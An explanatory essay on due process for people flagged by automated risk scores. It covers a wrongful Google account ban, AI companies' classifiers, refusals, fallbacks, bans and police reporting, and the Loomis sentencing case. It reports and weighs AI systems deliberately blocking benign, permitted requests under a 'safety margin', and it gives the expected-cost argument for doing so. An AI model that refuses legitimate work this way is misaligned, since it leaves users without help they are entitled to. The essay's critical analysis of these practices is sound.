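# Due process for people and AI systems flagged by automated risk scores

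## What is a risk score, and what is due process?

Companies and public bodies use statistical models to estimate who is likely to cause harm, and then act on the estimates. A judge may consider a defendant's estimated chance of reoffending. An AI company may refuse a request, pass it to a weaker model, suspend the account behind it or report the user because software gave the request or the account a high risk score. Due process means legal protections against mistaken or arbitrary decisions of this sort. Broadly, it gives you the right to know the case against you and to answer it before someone neutral. Judges developed these protections for decisions that officials make one at a time. Lawyers now disagree about how far the protections should extend when a model makes the first judgement and nobody looks at it until the person complains.

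A small incident in November 2026 illustrates most of the problem. On November 28, the programmer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled one of his accounts. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that Google said a bot had created the account or used it alongside several others. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, recounts that the lockout came while Dunnagan was trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Copes (2026), in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*, reports that activating a gifted trial on the long-idle account had tripped Google's automated fraud signals. Dunnagan and many other developers had wrongly guessed that Antigravity was to blame. Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part".

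A system of this kind usually turns its signals into a risk score, a number or category that a statistical model assigns to a person, account or request as an estimate of future or hidden harm. The operator picks a threshold and acts on scores above it. Such a score is a flag, and any limit on access that follows is a restriction. Dunnagan's was a secondary account, so he lost little. Someone who loses a main Google account loses email, photos and the ability to reset passwords for their other accounts through that email. Restrictions can also spread. That same weekend, the developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone, and that the freeze stopped his advertising income and YouTube earnings.

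Dunnagan received a notice, but it gave him Google's conclusion (a bot) without the facts behind it (an idle account, a sudden trial), so he could not usefully answer it. He could also have appealed, but it probably helped him more that millions of people saw his post and that an employee of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publicly promised to fix the problem. Sharma points out that most people in the same situation have only the appeal form.

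### From past cases to a number

Making a risk score starts with past cases whose outcome somebody already knows. Take a company that wants to catch hijacked accounts. It collects old accounts that its staff investigated and labels each one "hijacked" or "not hijacked". For every account it also records some features, which are facts that a computer can handle as numbers: days since the last login, whether the login came from a new country, whether the user had just started a trial. A program then fits a model, which means that it adjusts the weight on each feature until the model's estimates match the known outcomes as closely as it can get them. In the simplest kind of model the score is a weighted sum,

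score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a feature and each w is the weight that the fitting produced. A further formula can convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The company tests the model on labelled cases that it held back from the fitting, and if the results are good enough it starts scoring live accounts, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

Human judgement enters this procedure in at least two easily overlooked places, the label and the threshold. A court's records show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. A company's records show whom its staff suspended, so a model fitted to them will reproduce the staff's mistakes along with their correct decisions. The operator has to choose the threshold, because fitting the model doesn't determine it. That choice depends on how much the operator minds locking out an innocent user compared with letting a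 thief through, and a different company with the same model could reasonably choose a different threshold.

The scores that lawyers have argued about longest come from checklists used at sentencing. A typical one has perhaps a dozen items, such as age, earlier convictions and employment, each worth a fixed number of points. An officer fills it in, adds up the points and reads off a category: low, medium or high. A defendant who can see the sheet can find that the officer counted three convictions where there were two, correct the entry and redo the sum. (Sellers sometimes keep the weights secret, which is part of what the defendant objected to in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case of 2016.)

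AI companies screen conversations with classifiers, which are trained models that sort inputs into categories, in this case allowed and suspect. A classifier built from a language model takes the text of the conversation as its input. Software splits the text into small pieces and runs them through a network with millions or billions of weights to produce a number, which is roughly how much the conversation resembles those the developers labelled as, say, attempts to make a weapon. Unlike a sentencing checklist, the classifier has no entry for earlier convictions, and no single weight has a meaning that anyone could explain to the user. The checklist is used to predict what a person will do over the coming years, whereas the classifier is used to estimate what the person wants now. The text may not reveal this, since a nurse and a poisoner can type the same question about a lethal dose.

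Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, thinks governments should avoid models whose workings nobody can inspect. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that a "black box" gives the affected person no notice, and he recommends interpretable models, which show the factors and weights behind each prediction. He adds that a mature body of research shows interpretable models perform just as well as black boxes. That is plausible for data like the Durham pretrial supervision records he has worked on, where the inputs are facts in a file, but less obvious for free text, which has no short list of factors to publish.

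### The vocabulary of errors

A rule that sorts people into harmful and harmless has four possible outcomes. Flagging a harmful party is a true positive, and flagging a harmless one is a false positive. Passing over a harmful party is a false negative, and passing over a harmless one is a true negative. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more harmful parties but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better model or better information reduces both kinds of error at once.

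People confuse two other terms with accuracy. The base rate is the share of the population that is harmful. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged parties who are harmful, which is the figure a flagged person would most like to know. When the base rate is low, even a classifier that seldom errs can produce flags that are mostly false.

Google's response to the Dunnagan affair shows why the distinction matters. TechSpot reports that the company said false positives are extremely rare. Google has billions of users, so this could be true as a share of all accounts whether innocent people own one in a hundred of the locked accounts or one in two.

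### What due process consists of

The phrase "due process" comes from the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment puts the same duty on the states. Both amendments apply to governments and, with some exceptions, not to private companies. So when the software writer Gergely Orosz complained that Google can ban an account with "no due process", he was appealing to a standard of fairness, not making a constitutional claim. Due process is still the most developed such standard available.

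Lawyers divide due process into procedural and substantive halves (FindLaw, *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment*). Procedural due process governs the steps a government follows, while substantive due process limits what it may do to people whatever steps it follows. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, quotes terms for Antigravity that Google changed on December 1. Users who violate them may lose access to that tool, but with "no impact" on the rest of their Google account. This limit on the penalty resembles a substantive right. The same clause offers "an appeal path for re-enablement", which is procedural. Neither would have helped Dunnagan, who was locked out by the security system that guards all Google accounts.

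Procedural due process centers on notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker, according to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, a commentary on the Fourteenth Amendment. The notice must be clear enough for the recipient to work out what the government proposes and how to prevent it. The hearing must come "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", but it need not be in court. Depending on the stakes, the person may also have a right to question adverse witnesses, see the evidence, bring a lawyer, and receive a decision that gives reasons and rests on the evidence from the hearing.

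The Supreme Court disqualified a state optometry board of private practitioners from judging optometrists who worked for corporations. The board was not impartial, because its members stood to gain from a ruling against their competitors. But an agency that investigates a case can still be impartial when it decides that case. An organisation that reviews its own flags falls somewhere between these two situations.

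These protections apply only if the person has something that the clause protects. "Property" includes not only land and money but also benefits that existing rules entitle a person to. In *Goss v. Lopez*, the Court held that because Ohio had promised free schooling, it owed pupils some kind of hearing before suspending them, even for ten days. But a public university teacher whose one-year contract had run out was owed no hearing, because a hope of renewal is not an entitlement.

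### The three factors of Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure due process requires. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded he was no longer disabled. The letter gave reasons and invited more evidence. He wrote back disputing one point and saying the agency already had enough evidence. The government then ended his payments, and he sued, arguing that it owed him an oral hearing first.

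He had a strong precedent. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing close to a trial before officials cut off welfare, with a chance to confront witnesses and speak in person, because a family wrongly taken off welfare may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". But the Court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the majority opinion, which tells courts to weigh:

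- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, together with the probable value of any added or substitute safeguard;
- the public interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguard would cost.

On the private interest, the Court accepted that a worker whose disability benefits were wrongly stopped might wait more than a year for a final decision. It thought the hardship was probably smaller than in *Goldberg*, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty. The worker might have savings or other family income, and could turn to other government aid if the loss pushed the household below subsistence. The risk of error seemed modest because these decisions usually depend on written medical reports, where an oral hearing adds little. On cost, the Court reasoned that if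 payments continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one, and the money might eventually come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

The justices also had figures on error. The reversal rate was 58.6% among appealed reconsideration decisions and 3.3% overall. The Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence at any stage, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong given what the agency knew at the time. It also held that procedure should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". On that view, one mistaken suspension does not show that the procedure behind it is unfair.

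Eldridge received the reasons, a summary of the evidence, access to his file and a chance to reply before his payments stopped, though later readers sometimes treat his loss in court as permission for minimal procedure. Dunnagan had none of these protections before Google locked his account.

### Reasons for procedure besides accuracy

The second factor treats procedure as a way to avoid mistakes, and much of the case law does too. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values that due process should serve. Suppose a risk score were never wrong. Hearings would then be a waste of money if their only purpose were accuracy, but many people feel that something would still be missing without them.

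One value that due process may serve is dignity. Giving people an explanation and a chance to reply treats them as able to give reasons, rather than just sorting them. A related value is participation. People may want a part in decisions about their own lives even when they expect to lose, and they may want to dispute the rule as well as the facts. Due process also restrains power, because officials who must state reasons need to have them, which makes it harder to act on a whim or a grudge. Justia's account of due process begins with protection from the "arbitrary exercise of government power."

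A hearing that never changes the result seems to do little for anyone's dignity, and it costs as much as a useful one. This objection to hearings is weaker against explanations, which are often cheap, and it overlooks the other people a challenge can help. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can expose errors that affect many others. Dunnagan's complaint had that effect, and within days Google said it would let far more people unlock their accounts by text message. But that took a viral post, which a working appeals process would not require.

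### Three disputes inherited from sentencing

Judges and scholars had most of these arguments about sentencing tools before AI companies began scoring their users, and three of the disputes now apply to those user scores too. The first is whether any statistical score can meet the demand for individualisation, which is that a decision rest on facts about the person and not only on the record of a group the person resembles. The second is about contestability, or what information and access to a reviewer a flagged person needs to have a practical chance of showing that the decision was wrong and getting it changed. The third is about group-based prediction, which means inferring what one person will do from how often similar people did it. Critics ask whether that is fair to the person even when the statistics are sound.

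## How do AI companies restrict the users their classifiers flag?

How much these disputes matter to a flagged user depends on what the company does next. A user whose question about a blood test goes to a slightly weaker model loses very little, but one who is mistakenly reported to the police may never fully recover. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have a range of restrictions between these extremes. In rough order of severity, a company can refuse one request, pass it to a less capable model (a fallback), run extra checks on everything an account sends, temporarily suspend access to a model, ban the user, or report the user to the authorities. Software imposes the milder restrictions automatically. At OpenAI, human reviewers mostly get involved when the company is considering a ban or a report.

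### How software flags a request

Both companies run classifiers alongside the model that answers the user. Anthropic's are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). For its biology classifier, staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. They then produce examples that fit the rules and train the classifier on them. The trained classifier only approximates the rules, so a user who had read them still might not know why it flagged a particular message.

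OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. A fast classifier identifies conversations on those topics. A slower model then classifies each response using a list of threats, and the system blocks the high-risk ones. For the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, other classifiers also monitor internal activations, the numbers a model computes while composing an answer. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check confirms the harm or clears the answer. A user can therefore be stopped over text they never saw, which makes the flag hard to dispute.

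OpenAI's whole system caught 94.8% of the dangerous examples in a deliberately difficult biology test and 80.6% in a cybersecurity one. OpenAI does not report alongside these results what share of harmless requests the monitors stop.

### Refusals and fallbacks

When OpenAI blocks an answer, the user may see only "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says on a help page written for GPT-5.6 that such a notice does not by itself mean the user broke a rule, and suggests checking the request against the usage policies and trying a narrower version. Users can give feedback with a thumbs-down button. If their clearly harmless requests keep failing, they can write to support with the exact message, the time and a short description of the task, but they have to do so without knowing which part of the request caused the block.

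Refusals can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, that it trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests for dual-use knowledge, which can serve good or harmful purposes, from users flagged as potentially high risk. The overview doesn't mention notifying those users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes a similar policy on violence, under which ChatGPT answers more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs.

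Anthropic relies more on fallbacks, at least for Fable, the most capable model it offers to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, the system runs it again on a model from the weaker Opus line, tells the user that the model has switched, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Opus also has safeguards, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that most requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 never encounter them.

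When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to its model Fable, the user gets better notice than a bare refusal, and most people with an everyday question will still get a useful answer. But the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger them. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable produces any output, including those its biology classifier stops. The company says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and applies to the categories where false positives are rarest. An innocent biology student may still pay for a question that Fable never answered. The student can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to improve the classifiers, but the company does not promise to review the individual block.

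### The safety margin

Anthropic blocks many requests that it believes are probably harmless, and it does so on purpose. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders;
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a system with its owner's permission;
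- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign use, such as debugging or installing security patches.

Anthropic aims to block everything in the first two categories. It also blocks a large fraction of the third and expects to block some of the fourth by mistake. It calls this extra band the "safety margin". A wider margin means a lower threshold for blocking, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

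Some simple arithmetic explains why a careful company might do this. Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Let H be the cost of answering a harmful request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

If allowing a harmful request does a million times as much harm as blocking an innocent one, the company should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Nearly everyone it blocks near that threshold will be innocent. If a fallback still gives blocked users an answer, blocking does less harm, which justifies an even lower threshold.

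Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says it did this because the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and because people with bad intentions know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Real research can also look dangerous. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says the alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months longer.

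In August 2026 the company narrowed the block. It rewrote the biology constitution to allow more benign uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, made new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

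The 85% counts all fallbacks, so we can't tell from it how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. But Anthropic also says that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the original blocking was unnecessary for that purpose, and biology users faced it because the company released the model before the classifier was ready. That seems acceptable for a few weeks, since they could still use Opus. It would be harder to defend if it were permanent, because the company estimates H itself, and anyone who imagines a big enough catastrophe can justify blocking almost anything.

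OpenAI made a similar choice in July. It reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledged that the safeguards caused friction for innocent users, let them retry on a weaker model, and said it would start conservatively and adjust. For both companies, the argument works best for single requests. Suspending an account makes B much larger, so the same small probability of harm no longer justifies it.

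### Checks that follow the account

If an account sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that automated systems identify as potentially risky, OpenAI may then run additional checks on every request the account makes to the affected models. These checks apply to all subjects, so they can delay even a request for a recipe. Under the GPT-5.6 rules, a person's recent work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may also slow down their chats in ChatGPT.

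OpenAI tells the user that the request needs additional safety checks and offers to retry it on a faster but less capable model. The checks stop once the user's recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period has run out. New risky requests extend that period, so OpenAI gives no fixed duration. Pressing thumbs-down doesn't lift the checks, so the user can only wait or write to support.

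Some versions of the software still show an older message: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". It is more alarming than the newer message, but it makes clear that the user's history is the problem, whereas the newer one seems to be only about the request they just sent. Someone who has been asking about computer viruses for a novel would probably find the older message more useful, because they would know to explain their earlier questions.

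This restriction is more individual than most because it depends on what the account holder has done. But counting risky-looking requests also tends to flag people who work in security or biology. A professional who tests software for flaws might send hundreds of these requests in a week, compared with perhaps three from a criminal who needs one piece of help.

### Temporary loss of a model

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, without an OpenAI account. The app's developer sends their requests through OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to the model if this traffic crosses its thresholds for suspicious cybersecurity activity. Requests then return an error code. The restriction lasts seven days, but a developer who thinks it is mistaken can ask support to end it sooner. OpenAI warns that it is still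 calibrating these systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for one customer without revealing who the customer is. OpenAI may then cut off only the customer concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the developer's whole organisation, so one person's behaviour can stop the service for thousands of others. This raises a question of fairness similar to the one raised by group-based prediction.

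A second procedure covers risky biology and chemistry requests. OpenAI sets it out in a developer guide that still refers to GPT-5, although its sample code already calls GPT-6.1:

1. OpenAI sorts requests by level of risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

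The cybersecurity procedure imposes a seven-day suspension, whereas this one allows seven days to put things right before a suspension starts. An organisation can use that week to find the customer responsible. The warning email is the nearest equivalent in either company's rules to the letter that Eldridge received before his benefits stopped.

Under OpenAI's guide, a developer's individual customer has less protection than the organisation, which gets a warning and a deadline. When OpenAI has high confidence in a violation, it blocks the customer's identifier completely, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one. The customer can therefore lose access for good, with no appeal to OpenAI. The developer can arrange to receive the warning and deactivation notices, but the customer may learn of the block only if the developer passes the news on.

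ChatGPT users can now face short suspensions as well. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. In November the company announced a similar measure against attempts to find child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT will warn the user, explain the consequences, remove the conversation and lock the user out for 24 hours, though they can still reach specialist support. People who keep trying may face longer suspensions, and OpenAI may eventually close the account or report them to the authorities. This graduated response warns people early that something is wrong, and a mistaken first flag locks them out for a day.

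### Permanent bans

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff review flagged activity before the company bans anyone for violence. They consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review, or find a violation that deserves a ban. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts, and it tries to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal a ban.

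In cybersecurity and biology, OpenAI accounts that reach a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", a manual one. OpenAI can then add monitoring, block more of the account's requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw the most advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. In its system card, OpenAI calls enforcement against whole accounts "a coarse tool" and concedes that it may catch valuable defensive work.

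Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaches of its terms, and for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. It also issues warnings, which users can dispute by email. A banned user can log in to reach an appeal form, delete the account and usually export their data, although the violation may limit what they can take. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can request a review with a button. These are real advantages over losing a main Google account along with the email inside it. But Anthropic sets no deadline for answering an appeal, and it says that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch. Someone who uses Claude for work could win the appeal after losing the job. (How many bans and successful appeals there are is a matter for the section on error rates.)

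### Trusted access and age checks

All these restrictions share the problem that a legitimate user and a malicious one can type the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code and may want either to repair the code or to attack it. With trusted access, OpenAI gets around this problem by asking users to show who they are and what they are doing, and relaxing its safeguards for those it approves.

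Trusted access moves the burden of proof to users. In Eldridge's case, a state agency gathered evidence before it stopped his payments. Under trusted access, the safeguards already restrict everyone, and users who want more access must show why they should have it. This is reasonable up to a point, because users know their own purposes and the company can't determine them from a prompt. One approval can also prevent hundreds of mistaken flags.

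Daybreak, OpenAI's current cybersecurity scheme, has two levels of access. Individuals over 18 can apply for the lower level, Blue, but only businesses can apply for the higher one, Red. Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red relaxes them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher therefore has no ordinary route to relaxed safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, however good their record, though OpenAI says it has made some exceptions. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security capabilities, their planned work and their identity, and a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI is also restricting access in jurisdictions it considers high-risk, and approved organisations can't extend their access to customers. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak doesn't describe any appeal for rejected applicants.

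Trust plays an even clearer role at Anthropic. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes that Anthropic recently expanded. For biology, OpenAI also vets organisations.

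Students, hobbyists, independent researchers and anyone whose employer won't apply for them are the most likely to miss out on trusted access. Some of them will be as harmless as the people who get it. An employer's name is evidence of a person's purpose but not proof, and relying on it is another way of predicting what people will do from the group they belong to. Trusted access probably reduces mistakes overall but concentrates the remaining ones on people without an institution behind them.

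OpenAI estimates from behaviour and other signals whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, keeps updating the estimate, and moves suspected teenagers to a more restricted version. Constantin reports that this version will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems even from users who show no violent intent. Adults mistaken for teenagers will lose access to it too, but they can confirm their age through Persona, an outside verification company. An outsider can check a person's age, so this appeal can settle the matter, which an argument about intentions often can't. It still requires adults who have done nothing wrong to give personal information to another company, and some will prefer to accept the restriction.

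### Reports to the police

Unlike an account suspension, a report to the police can't be reversed. OpenAI's rules on reporting came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. According to DW, the 18-year-old attacker killed their mother and stepbrother at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before dying by suicide.

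OpenAI banned a Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it because they found no "credible and imminent planning". Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) adds that OpenAI had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, write that the software flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated a referral.

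The RCMP has confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). Once the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. So the classifier and the ban both worked as designed in June 2025, and the failures came afterwards, in the human decision about whether to alert the police and in the detection of the banned user's second account.

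*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's standard at the time as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company has kept the words "imminent and credible" but applies them more flexibly. Reviewers may now refer someone who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated thresholds.

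Some of this work began several months before her letter, and so before the shooting, but it hadn't led OpenAI to reopen the case. Solomon later asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year. According to Osman (2026), Solomon said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him such reassessments had already started. Altman has since apologised to the town.

AI companies now face pressure mostly to report more users to the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, finds that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent, but victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September (The New York Times, 2026). British Columbia sued later that month (Moon, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Nobody has brought a comparable wave of lawsuits over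 unnecessary reports. Geist, a law professor, argues that governments should demand more transparency from AI companies instead of wider reporting to police.

In hindsight, OpenAI clearly should have made this report. But a general rule for reporting users to the police also has to account for novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers who say terrible things they don't mean, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous for them. A company can't reasonably give a suspected attacker notice and a week to reply, so the protection for innocent people has to come before the report, from reviewers who read the context and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of those people posed a real danger. It has promised a Community Safety Report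 for early 2027.

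## What have courts said about risk scores in sentencing?

Some American courts have ruled that a judge may consider a risk score but may not let it decide the sentence. The best-known statement of this rule is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Similarly, when a classifier's score flags an OpenAI user for violence, reviewers read the surrounding conversation before they ban the user.

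### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him as a repeat offender with five crimes: recklessly endangering safety, trying to flee a traffic officer, driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and two firearms offences. Loomis said he drove the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to the fleeing and driving charges, and the prosecutors dropped the other three but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

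The judge ordered a background report, which included scores from COMPAS, a risk tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate, from one to ten, the risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the right sentence.

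The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge also assumed that Loomis had at least some part in the shooting. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

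Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge couldn't know how COMPAS had compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin. The judge said he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings and would have given the same sentence without them.

### Three claims and the court's answers

Loomis first argued that due process entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the scores because Northpointe kept its formula secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information that the defence never saw. The US Supreme Court held that this denied the defendant due process, since he had no chance to deny or explain the information.

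The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis was better off than Gardner. Loomis had the same report as the judge, with the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. If the form was wrong to list twelve earlier arrests, he could say so. He could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

That answer covers mistakes in the inputs but not in the formula. If COMPAS gave far too much weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, Loomis could confirm that all twelve arrests had happened but would have no way to discover the problem. The court also had only mixed evidence of the tool's accuracy. A New York study had found it satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found it reliable for reoffending in general but below the usual standard for violence. Wisconsin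 had not finished testing it on its own population. The court said it was in no position to judge this research.

Loomis's second claim was that basing his sentence on group data violated his right to an individual sentence. According to Northpointe's user guide, the tool does predict the behaviour of groups. Wisconsin's corrections department explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court accepted that a sentence determined by such a score would raise a due process problem. But it thought that considering the score alongside other evidence tells a judge more about the defendant, which helps the judge individualise the sentence. It expected judges to disregard scores that didn't fit the defendant, much as the department expected its staff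 to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

The third claim concerned gender. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it, again because the formula was secret. Loomis thought being male might count towards the score. The state said the department gave everyone the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same gender. Loomis objected to both methods. The court replied that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender, and had not brought a constitutional equal protection claim, which might have been a better fit.

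The court's approval of COMPAS's use of gender is the weakest part of the opinion. Gender may well improve the predictions, but nobody in the courtroom could describe how the tool used it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining the tool, but the court refused over her dissent.

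### The conditions

Loomis lost, but the court restricted how Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS from then on. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat them as the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Finally, any report that contains the scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

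- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and works out the scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, has not been validated for Wisconsin, and needs constant monitoring as populations change;
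- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack put the rule more briefly in a separate opinion. A court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

The distinction is harder to apply than it sounds, because the court also said that judges may use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. If two people would otherwise both go to prison, and the judge gives only one of them probation because of a low score, the other is in prison partly because of a higher score, even if the judge never cited it.

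*Algorithms and sentencing*, published by the research institute Brookings, identifies a related problem. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. If that is the test, judges may use a score only when it doesn't affect the sentence, so there is little point in having it. The rule against "determinative" scores makes more sense if "determinative" means sufficient on its own. A judge could then let a score tip a close case, as long as the other evidence could also support the sentence. But this reading gives defendants less protection, because the score would still be the reason for a longer sentence in a close case.

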